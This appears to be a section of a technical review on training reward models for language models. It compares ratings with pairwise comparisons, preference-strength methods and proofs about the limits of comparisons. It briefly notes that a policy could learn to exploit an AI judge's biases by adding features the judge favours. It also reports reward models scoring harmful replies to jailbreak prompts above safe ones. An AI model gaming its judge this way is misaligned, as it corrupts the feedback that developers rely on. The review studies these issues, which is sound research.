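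The team also asked some workers to explain their judgements. In one example, the instruction asked for a question with a blank, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the longer one. One of them explained that it "manages to make a riddle" of the task, while the shorter response was boring. The workers who scored the longer response on its own went through the rules it had broken, and its final score was 2, compared with 4 for the shorter response.

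This suggests that people who score a response check it against the instructions, while people who compare two responses look for differences between them. But this is only one example, and the general pattern is unclear. In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues describe almost the opposite tendency, in which workers give dense responses higher scores but prefer accurate ones in comparisons.

To test the effect on training, the team also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

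| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that each way of judging favours the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. The first row supports this fairly well, but with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point gap in the second row could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer with a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The version trained on scores won by 5.7 points under scoring, and the version trained on comparisons won by 3.4 points under comparison. The pattern remained when they turned the scores into pairs and trained both versions with the same loss, so it seems to come from the labels.

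If this holds generally, users might notice less improvement than OpenAI's win rates imply. Its teams trained on comparisons and measured success mostly by asking people to compare responses, but someone who uses an assistant usually sees one response at a time, which is closer to scoring.

### Scoring first, then comparing

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same contractors score responses and compare them. The contractors saw a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and how strongly they preferred it. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as too bad to compare. Most pairs were judged by three to five contractors.

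Scores and comparisons agreed closely here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores. Bansal and colleagues found much less agreement, and the procedure probably explains much of the difference. These contractors saw both responses together and had just scored them, so many of their comparisons may simply have repeated their scores. The comparisons still added some detail, because the contractors showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

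The team filtered the comparisons by keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropping the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart and the 22% on which they averaged to no preference. Agreement between contractors rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement.

They then trained reward models, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

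| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then ordinary comparisons | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons with stronger preferences counting for more | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on scores beat those trained on ordinary comparisons by 1.5 points on RewardBench, even though the benchmark only tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. The gap almost vanished when the loss also included how strongly the contractors preferred a response. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss includes all the information the contractors recorded.

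The differences were larger on some types of prompt than they were overall. Ordinary comparisons did better than scores on reasoning prompts (97.9 against 95.8) but worse on safety prompts (90.5 against 94.6), so a benchmark with a different mix of prompts could have ranked them differently.

Combining the two kinds of feedback gave the best result. Exaggerating the change that the comparisons had made to the model's weights then brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. But the combined model was trained on two sets of labels, so part of its lead may come from more human labeling.

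In early experiments, the team also tried turning scores into comparisons, as Böhm and colleagues had, with disappointing results. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even when one is clearly preferable, and a comparison derived from the scores loses that preference.

Scores have one practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. A reward model trained on helpfulness scores gives numbers that usually fall between 0 and 4, and each has a meaning, such as 3 for "mostly helpful", so a developer can use the model to remove training examples that fall below a chosen standard. The team's best comparison-based reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which have no fixed meaning.

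### AI judges since 2025

Much of the newer work tests language models as judges. It bears directly on AI feedback, and only loosely on what people do.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features can sway an AI judge. They added features that the judge favored but that didn't improve a response. This reversed about 35% of the judge's comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by its scores. A policy trained on such comparisons could learn to add the same features.

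Other results favour comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, and among four responses there was nearly always a tie for first place. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always chose a winner, and its choices reflected real differences that did not show in the scores.

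These findings may have the same cause. If a judge scores responses with only a few values, a small bias in favour of a response or a small improvement in its quality often won't change its score. In a comparison, either can decide the result. Scores would then be safer when a policy might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and comparisons would be better for choosing among good responses of similar quality.

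Scores from AI judges are also unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models each rated the same responses ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher score only 50.1% of the time. Ties count as failures, and they are probably common because the judges also gave high scores to many of the worse responses.

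A judge's comparisons can contradict one another, for example by forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A single set of scores can't produce such a cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a measure of how often a judge's comparisons contradict one another.

In robotics, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tests reward models' scores and comparisons against human ratings of 1,000 examples. The best of the smaller models had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.55 when it compared examples and 0.42 when it scored them. Every other model tested also did better when comparing.

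### Why the results conflict

| Study | Who judged | What the researchers varied | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A formula | Type of label and loss | Comparisons for robots, neither for Atari |
| Böhm and colleagues | Crowd workers, who only scored | Loss | Comparisons, slightly |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Two groups of students | Question and loss | Neither for agreement, scores for learning |
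| Bansal and colleagues | Two groups of workers, and GPT-3.5 | Question and loss | Depended on how people judged the results |
| Wang and colleagues | One group of contractors, who did both | Question and loss | About equal, and best combined |

The studies conflict partly because they used different tests. Böhm and colleagues tested whether reward models ranked summaries correctly, which is what a pairwise loss trains them to do. Kreutzer and colleagues ranked translations of different sentences on one scale, which favors training on scores. Training a policy depends mostly on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could do poorly on the translation test and still be useful.

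The number of judgements also matters, because scores improve a great deal when researchers can standardise each person's scores and average over several people. This was easy with the students, who each gave hundreds of scores and together gave up to 16 for each translation. The eBay ratings that had failed earlier came from ordinary shoppers, with only about two per title, and researchers can't tell how strict a shopper is from a single rating. Comparisons don't need to be corrected for strictness, so their advantage should be greatest when many people each contribute a few labels, and smallest when a few trained labellers each contribute hundreds.

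How close the paired responses were in quality also explains some of the conflict between the studies. Alpaca's responses to the same prompt were often about equally good, and people disagreed about them whether they scored or compared them. Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs that differed in quality, and Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which contractors had no clear preference. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that closeness also explains much of AI judges' inconsistency and much of their disagreement with people, and that the closest pairs often matter least for ranking systems correctly.

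People often change their own judgments of close pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If a policy produces very similar responses, comparisons between them will therefore be noisy, however carefully people work. Scores would often tie on the same pairs, which looks more consistent but may only hide the same uncertainty.

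The source of the labels also matters. Christiano's experiment involved no human inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues' reward models learned from GPT-3.5's tendencies, such as giving mostly 5s and 6s, even when people judged the results.

A fairer test would have the same people score some responses and compare others, in random order, with the same number of paid hours for each format. Most of these researchers matched the responses rather than the hours, so their results are of little use for comparing costs. Bansal and colleagues do report that GPT-3.5 cost $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, with each comparison made in both orders. At those rates, scoring five responses to a prompt cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs cost about 13.

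## Graded comparisons and preference strength

Wang and colleagues nearly closed the gap between scores and comparisons by asking contractors how strongly they preferred the better response and including their answers in the loss. If this works in general, people could keep making comparisons, which are easier than scores, and the reward model could still learn how much better one response is than the other. Researchers have tried to infer this from grades such as "much better", ties, how quickly people answer, and how much they would pay.

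### What a plain comparison leaves out

In the blue sky example, the labeller found A slightly better than B and much better than C. A plain comparison records both judgements simply as wins for A. If two responses are equally good and there is no tie option, the labeller has to pick one.

The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people disagree about them, which may be the wrong measure. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in both cases, so the model would give the two corrections about the same reward gap, although the medical correction matters far more.

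Grades are useful only if they carry information, and they seem to. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs with a "much better" judgement, because people repeat those judgements more consistently. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks for agreement between people in HelpSteer3, a public set of graded comparisons. It sets aside one annotator's judgement of each pair and keeps the pair only if the other annotators agree on the winner. The more strongly the others preferred a response, the more reliably the first annotator preferred it too. This doesn't show that the steps between grades are equal, and it doesn't distinguish a big difference in quality from a pair that is just easy to judge.

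### Fixed margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

In *Llama 2* (2023), developers at Meta describe asking annotators to choose a response and then one of four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They put the grade into the loss as a margin $m$:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

The margin pushes the reward model to score the two responses in a pair further apart when the pair has a strong preference grade. The table shows its effect on a pair whose scores already differ by 2, using the larger of two sets of margins the team tried.

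| Grade | Margin | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Better | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The loss on a "significantly better" pair does not fall to 0.13 until the gap reaches 5. The team found that the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs whose responses clearly differed, and argued that accuracy on such pairs matters most for the final chat model.

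The margin has two weaknesses. Someone has to choose its values, and nobody had measured whether "significantly better" means three times as much as "slightly better". It also sets no upper limit on the gap between the two responses' scores, so the loss for a "slightly better" pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and the reward model never learns from the grade that the two responses are close.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This may be because a large dataset contains enough disagreement about similar pairs to show the sizes of the gaps without grades. Meta still collected four grades, but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, it merged the top two and discarded pairs with the others, so the grades served to filter out close pairs.

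For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also edited the winning response to improve it. This gave a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the original winner second and the loser last.

Other developers use a model to estimate preference strength. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 pairs, each weighted by GPT-4o's estimate of how much better the chosen response was. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting each margin from the reward model's own confidence. That is much cheaper than paying people for grades, but it adds no information about what people think.

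### Learning the cut-points

Margins are one of several ways to build grades into the loss by hand. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), also lists soft labels, which replace "A won" with a probability that A is better. One version treats the four grades as chances of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% that the chosen response is better. Unlike a margin, a soft label gives each grade a target gap between the two responses' rewards (about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6), but these targets still depend on percentages that a developer made up.

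Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate these numbers from the data instead. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". It works as follows:

1. The reward model scores both responses, and the software subtracts one score from the other to get the gap $s$.
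2. Cut-points divide the range of possible gaps into one interval for each grade.
3. The labeller perceives the gap with some random error. The chance that they choose a given grade or a lower one is $\sigma(\zeta - s)$, where $\zeta$ is the cut-point at the top of that grade's interval.
4. Subtracting each of these chances from the next gives the chance of each separate grade.

Suppose the gap between A and B is 1.2 and the cut-points are −1, 0 and 1.

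| Labeller's view of A | Interval | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −1 | $\sigma(-2.2)$ | 0.10 |
| Slightly worse | −1 to 0 | $\sigma(-1.2) - \sigma(-2.2)$ | 0.13 |
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 | $\sigma(-0.2) - \sigma(-1.2)$ | 0.22 |
| Much better | Above 1 | $1 - \sigma(-0.2)$ | 0.55 |

The last two chances add up to 0.77, which is what the plain Bradley-Terry formula gives for a gap of 1.2. The method therefore matches Bradley-Terry's probability of winning and also predicts the grade.

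The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the labeller chose. If the labeller chose "slightly better", the loss is 1.52. It would be lowest if the gap between the two scores were 0.5, the middle of the interval for that grade, so training pulls the scores closer together, which no margin can do.

Training adjusts the cut-points along with the reward model, so the grades don't have to be equally spaced. For example, if labellers rarely choose "much better", its cut-point moves further from zero. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried forcing the cut-points to be symmetrical, so that "much worse" starts as far below zero as "much better" starts above it.

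The developer still has to choose the strength of a penalty on large cut-points. Without the penalty, once the model puts every training pair in the right interval, each doubling of all the rewards and cut-points together lowers the loss further. The team proved this and saw the cut-points keep growing in practice. The penalty fixed the problem, but its best strength varied with the model and the dataset.

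### How well the cut-points work

The team trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which use seven grades including a tie. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. The table shows each method's average over the six results.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut-points, symmetrical | 78.5% | 63.8% |
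| Learned cut-points, free | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Learned cut-points, with a penalty for each one on the wrong side of the gap | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Fixed margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Fixed weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Fixed soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetrical version did best on average, but it beat all three fixed methods in only seven of the twelve tests. The other two versions did no better than fixed margins or weights. The team ran each combination once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

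A test with corrupted labels gives an idea of how much luck matters. Afsharrad and colleagues moved training labels up or down by one grade at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three-quarters of them shifted, and 84.6% with all of them shifted. The researchers attribute the result to the cut-points, which can adjust to the shifted labels. But a shift of one grade never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, so the result may also mean that the exact grade adds little to RewardBench accuracy. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which does reverse many preferences, reduced accuracy to 75.7%.

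The cut-points are more clearly useful for predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetrical version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the fixed methods, with cut-points added after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. (On HelpSteer3's validation data, the symmetrical version reached about 55% and 85%.)

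The team's most striking figure is an 87% drop in the severity of errors. When the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, the worse response scored 3.83 higher on average, against 0.50 with learned cut-points. These numbers aren't comparable, because the penalty on cut-points also keeps the rewards small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by eight would reduce its average to 0.48 without correcting any errors. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

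### What ties are worth

Liu and colleagues use graded labels to reduce noise. They convert each label to a number between 0 and 1 representing the share of people who would prefer option A. A tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. Their only assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that the average label equals the true share, whatever scale people use.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer A. The table shows labels that satisfy the assumption on three scales.

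| Options | Labels people give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 (80% of people), 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| A, B or a tie | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Five grades | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |

All three scales lead to the same answer with unlimited data, but a single label on a finer scale tends to be closer to it. A team would need almost three times as many plain choices as choices with a tie option to estimate the 80% with the same precision. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity. This complexity measures how easily a model can fit random noise, and it limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data.

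Real labellers could easily break the assumption. If everyone prefers A but cautious people click "slightly better", the average is below 1 and the label understates the agreement. The team suggests telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. That would give the grade a definite meaning, but labellers would have to guess what other people think. The grade would also measure agreement, so correcting a spelling error would again count as much as correcting medical advice if people agreed equally on both.

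Their experiments used a large reward model instead of people to produce the labels, which satisfied the assumption by design. They trained two small reward models five times on each scale and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, B or a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
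| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training data, all the scales performed within a percentage point of each other.

In a second experiment, the team kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied how many were ties. Replacing a quarter to three-quarters of the decisive pairs with ties raised accuracy on similar data by 0.4 to 1.7 points but made no consistent difference on RewardBench. Training on only ties failed completely, because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

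Ties had a much larger effect on the model's confidence. The Gemma model's average loss on new pairs, measured against the large model's probabilities, was 6.48 when it was trained without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the training pairs were tied. A model that always predicts 50% would score 0.69. The Gemma model trained without ties ranked about 94% of similar pairs correctly but was far too confident about them. A tie pulls the two scores together, which counteracts the comparison loss's tendency to keep widening the gap between them.

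If human ties work the same way, InstructGPT's developers lost useful data when they dropped tied pairs. But human ties are harder to interpret, because people may also call a tie when they can't tell which response is better, unless they have a separate option for that. Christiano and colleagues gave their judges one.

An older way to handle ties is the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, which adds a number $\lambda$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

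$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \lambda e^{r(B)}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 2 and the responses are equally good, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a one-third chance. Training can find $\lambda$, because the Rao-Kupper model is the same as ordinal regression with cut-points at $-\ln\lambda$ and $\ln\lambda$. This largely resolves the objection by Liu and colleagues that developers would have to tune $\lambda$, and additional parameters for a scale with more grades.

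### Strength from response times and agreement

A slider allows finer answers than any set of grades. Wilde, Biyik, Sadigh and Smith proposed one in 2021 for teaching robots, where a person shows how strongly they prefer one movement over another. But people may differ as much in how they use a slider as in how they use a rating scale. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) add that asking for preference strength takes extra effort and that people aren't always good judges of their own certainty.

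One method uses data that a project may already have, such as response times, as a sign of preference strength. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Raw response times are misleading, because some people read faster than others and some texts are longer. The method therefore compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only the order of the times.

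Within each group, the software sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item at the bottom. The reward model then learns to reproduce this ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula, using the gap between the two responses' scores in each comparison instead of individual scores. The dummy item has a gap of zero, so ranking every comparison above it trains the model to score each preferred response above its rival.

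Suppose an annotator answers one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward model's gaps are 1.7 for the fast answer and 0.5 for the slow one, the method's loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.76. The plain Bradley-Terry loss totals 0.64 in both cases. With only one comparison in a group, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, and trained 30 reward models for each source of preference strength.

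| Source of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Response time | Performed poorly |
| The annotator's own grade ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, which could easily be chance |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |

The failure of response times may be specific to this dataset. Annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the time spent deciding. The annotators' own grades had only two levels, and the method can learn only from groups that contain both levels.

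Agreement among annotators was the best signal of preference strength, and it let the method match Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But paying four people instead of one to judge each pair would cost far more than the 30% reduction saves. The result is most useful to teams that already collect several judgements per pair and keep only the majority view.

The team also trained policies on three simulated robot tasks and a driving task, using exact differences in reward as the preference strengths. These policies generally did better than those trained with Bradley-Terry, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

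### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the model that people would prefer overall. They propose asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Every dollar is worth the same, unlike the steps on a rating scale.

The researchers hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that naming a price added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per judgement. The researchers divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation so that a generous labeller wouldn't count for more than a frugal one.

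In one example with a high scaled price (6.34), the prompt asks for common data structures. One response lists them and the other is a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low scaled price (0.13), both responses explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative.

To train on a price $w$, Whitfill and Slocum use squared error on the gap:

$$\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) - w\big)^2$$

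Grading each comparison gives every pair a target gap in reward, and the labeller still judges one response against another. Experiments have applied this method to DPO's implied rewards.

The payments were hypothetical, but the researchers cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are broadly similar. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the scaling would remove the exaggeration. It wouldn't help if people exaggerated more for some things than for others, for example by naming a high price for a safety improvement because it seems the right thing to do. The researchers also tried asking how large an improvement was relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and they kept both kinds of answer, so some of the labels aren't prices.

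The dataset also reflects a few people's priorities, because it had five labellers and one judgement per pair. Several labellers judged a small separate set and agreed about 67% of the time, somewhat less than InstructGPT's contractors did.

In the main result, the model trained on prices predicted the prices of new pairs with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This test favours the price-trained model because it was trained to reduce exactly this error, while DPO has no target for the size of a gap. If DPO's gaps had the same average and spread as the prices but were otherwise unrelated to them, predicting the average price for every pair would halve DPO's error without distinguishing any pair from another. A fairer test would check whether each model ranked the pairs correctly by importance.

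The researchers also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. But the model's logistic curve describes how people choose between two responses with a given gap, not how common large and small gaps are in a dataset.

Three experiments compared price-based training with DPO. The first used pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the labellers who set the prices also made the overall choice, and may have done so by adding up their own prices. The researchers had also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one because its results were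 promising.

The second experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model in place of labellers. Training on exact differences in reward achieved more after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much perfect information about preference strength would help, though people can't provide it.

The third experiment used the real prices and the same language model.

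| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with higher-priced pairs counting for more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices did better than DPO on important pairs and worse on matters of style, as one would hope. But both models favoured the preferred response barely more often than chance. The results also changed a great deal with $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the price-trained model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both figures were 34%, well below chance. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for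 this experiment. They describe the Arena-Hard result as 55% more wins, which is a difference of 2.1 percentage points.

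## Proofs about what comparisons leave undetermined

Several proofs show that a developer cannot work everything out from plain comparisons, even with unlimited data and honest judges, and so may still need grades or prices. Each proof depends on assumptions about how people choose, and some of the limits disappear when those assumptions change.

### Importance across prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always pick the model a developer would most want if it uses only a record of which response won on each prompt. They proposed asking labellers for prices because of this result.

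The theorem starts from a developer who can rank whole models. The developer's judgement about a single prompt is their choice between two models that differ only on that prompt. If the ranking is complete, consistent and meets two standard conditions from decision theory, it is equivalent to adding up values over all the prompts:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the value of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer's choices between models determine these values except for a constant on each prompt and one overall scale. Comparisons between responses determine far less, because making the values on one prompt ten times larger, while leaving the rest unchanged, doesn't change which responses win.

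The proof uses two models, M and N, that differ on only two prompts. For example, M could give a safe drug dose on the first prompt where N gives a dangerous one, and N could write a better birthday poem on the second.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the better response to developer 1 | Value to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | M | 10 | 1 |
| Birthday poem | N | 1 | 10 |

Developer 2 might run a greetings-card service whose customers hardly ever ask about drugs. Developer 1 prefers M by 9 and developer 2 prefers N by 9, but they agree about which response is better on every prompt. Their comparison data are therefore identical, and any method will return the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers agree on all of those too. (Whitfill and Slocum treat these as two rankings that a single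 developer might have, so the problem doesn't come from disagreement among users.)

The theorem matters only when training has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. If training could produce a model that gives both the safe dose and the better poem, comparisons would be enough to identify that model. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Trade-offs would produce this result, but ordinary overfitting could too.

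The theorem is also limited to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Asking people to compare two improvements and say which matters more would immediately distinguish the two developers. Asking them to compare whole models would work too, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

The best reply to the theorem is that real choices are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, developer 1 would pick the safe dose 99.995% of the time and the better poem only 73% of the time. For developer 2 these percentages would be swapped, so the two datasets would no longer match. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that all of a person's values could be recovered, up to a constant, from enough repeated choices by that person. Real datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair, but a reward model can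 partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs.

In practice, large reward gaps are very hard to measure from comparisons. With a gap of 5, a person picks the lower-reward response about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. If a labeller clicks the wrong button 1% of the time, those errors would hide the difference between the two gaps. Liu, Shi and Sun give the general rule that the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. A comparison with a 99% win rate therefore carries about 1/25 as much information as one with an even split.

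Win rates may not measure how much a difference matters. Even with perfectly measured win rates, the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice in Whitfill and Slocum's example would look equally important. Noise in people's choices reveals importance only if people hesitate more over trivial differences than over serious ones. That is plausible for matters of taste, but not for small mistakes that anyone can spot.

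### When users disagree

Comparisons can also mislead when they come from people who want different things. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0.8, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But B has the higher average value, 0.88 against 0.60, because the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B.

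A second population could produce the same comparisons. If 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0.8 and B at 1, then A still wins 60% of the time, but its average value is 0.92 and B's is 0.40. A method that has only the comparisons can't distinguish between the two populations.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The missing information, which the paper calls hidden context, is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is and which instructions they were following.

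Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. It may not when the variation differs between responses, as it does when one response matters a great deal to a few people.

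### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when people disagree, a reward model learns to rank responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other responses.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose people compare all $m$ responses to a prompt equally often, and training can give each response any score. The Bradley-Terry loss is at its lowest when, for every response $y$,

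$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \text{ over } z)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is $y$'s Borda count. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, the ranking of A and B can depend on which other responses people saw. Suppose the policy also produces C, a slightly worse version of B. The majority value C at 0.7 and the minority value it at 0.9.

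| Response | Average value | Win rate against the other response, without C | Average win rate with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.88 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 0.78 | – | 20% |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind. Everyone prefers B to C, so B wins more of its comparisons. C comes last, even though its average value is well above A's.

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this can happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

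The proof also lets every response have its own score, whereas a real reward model computes scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The Borda count can't fail in this way. The failure comes from restricting the model, so switching to ratings wouldn't rule it out.

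Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in response to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

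| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction produced each label, so it learned a compromise. The team's alternative predicts a range of possible values for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. When the team used the same model's average prediction instead, the figure was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's, so all of the gain came from the cautious scoring. The team tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

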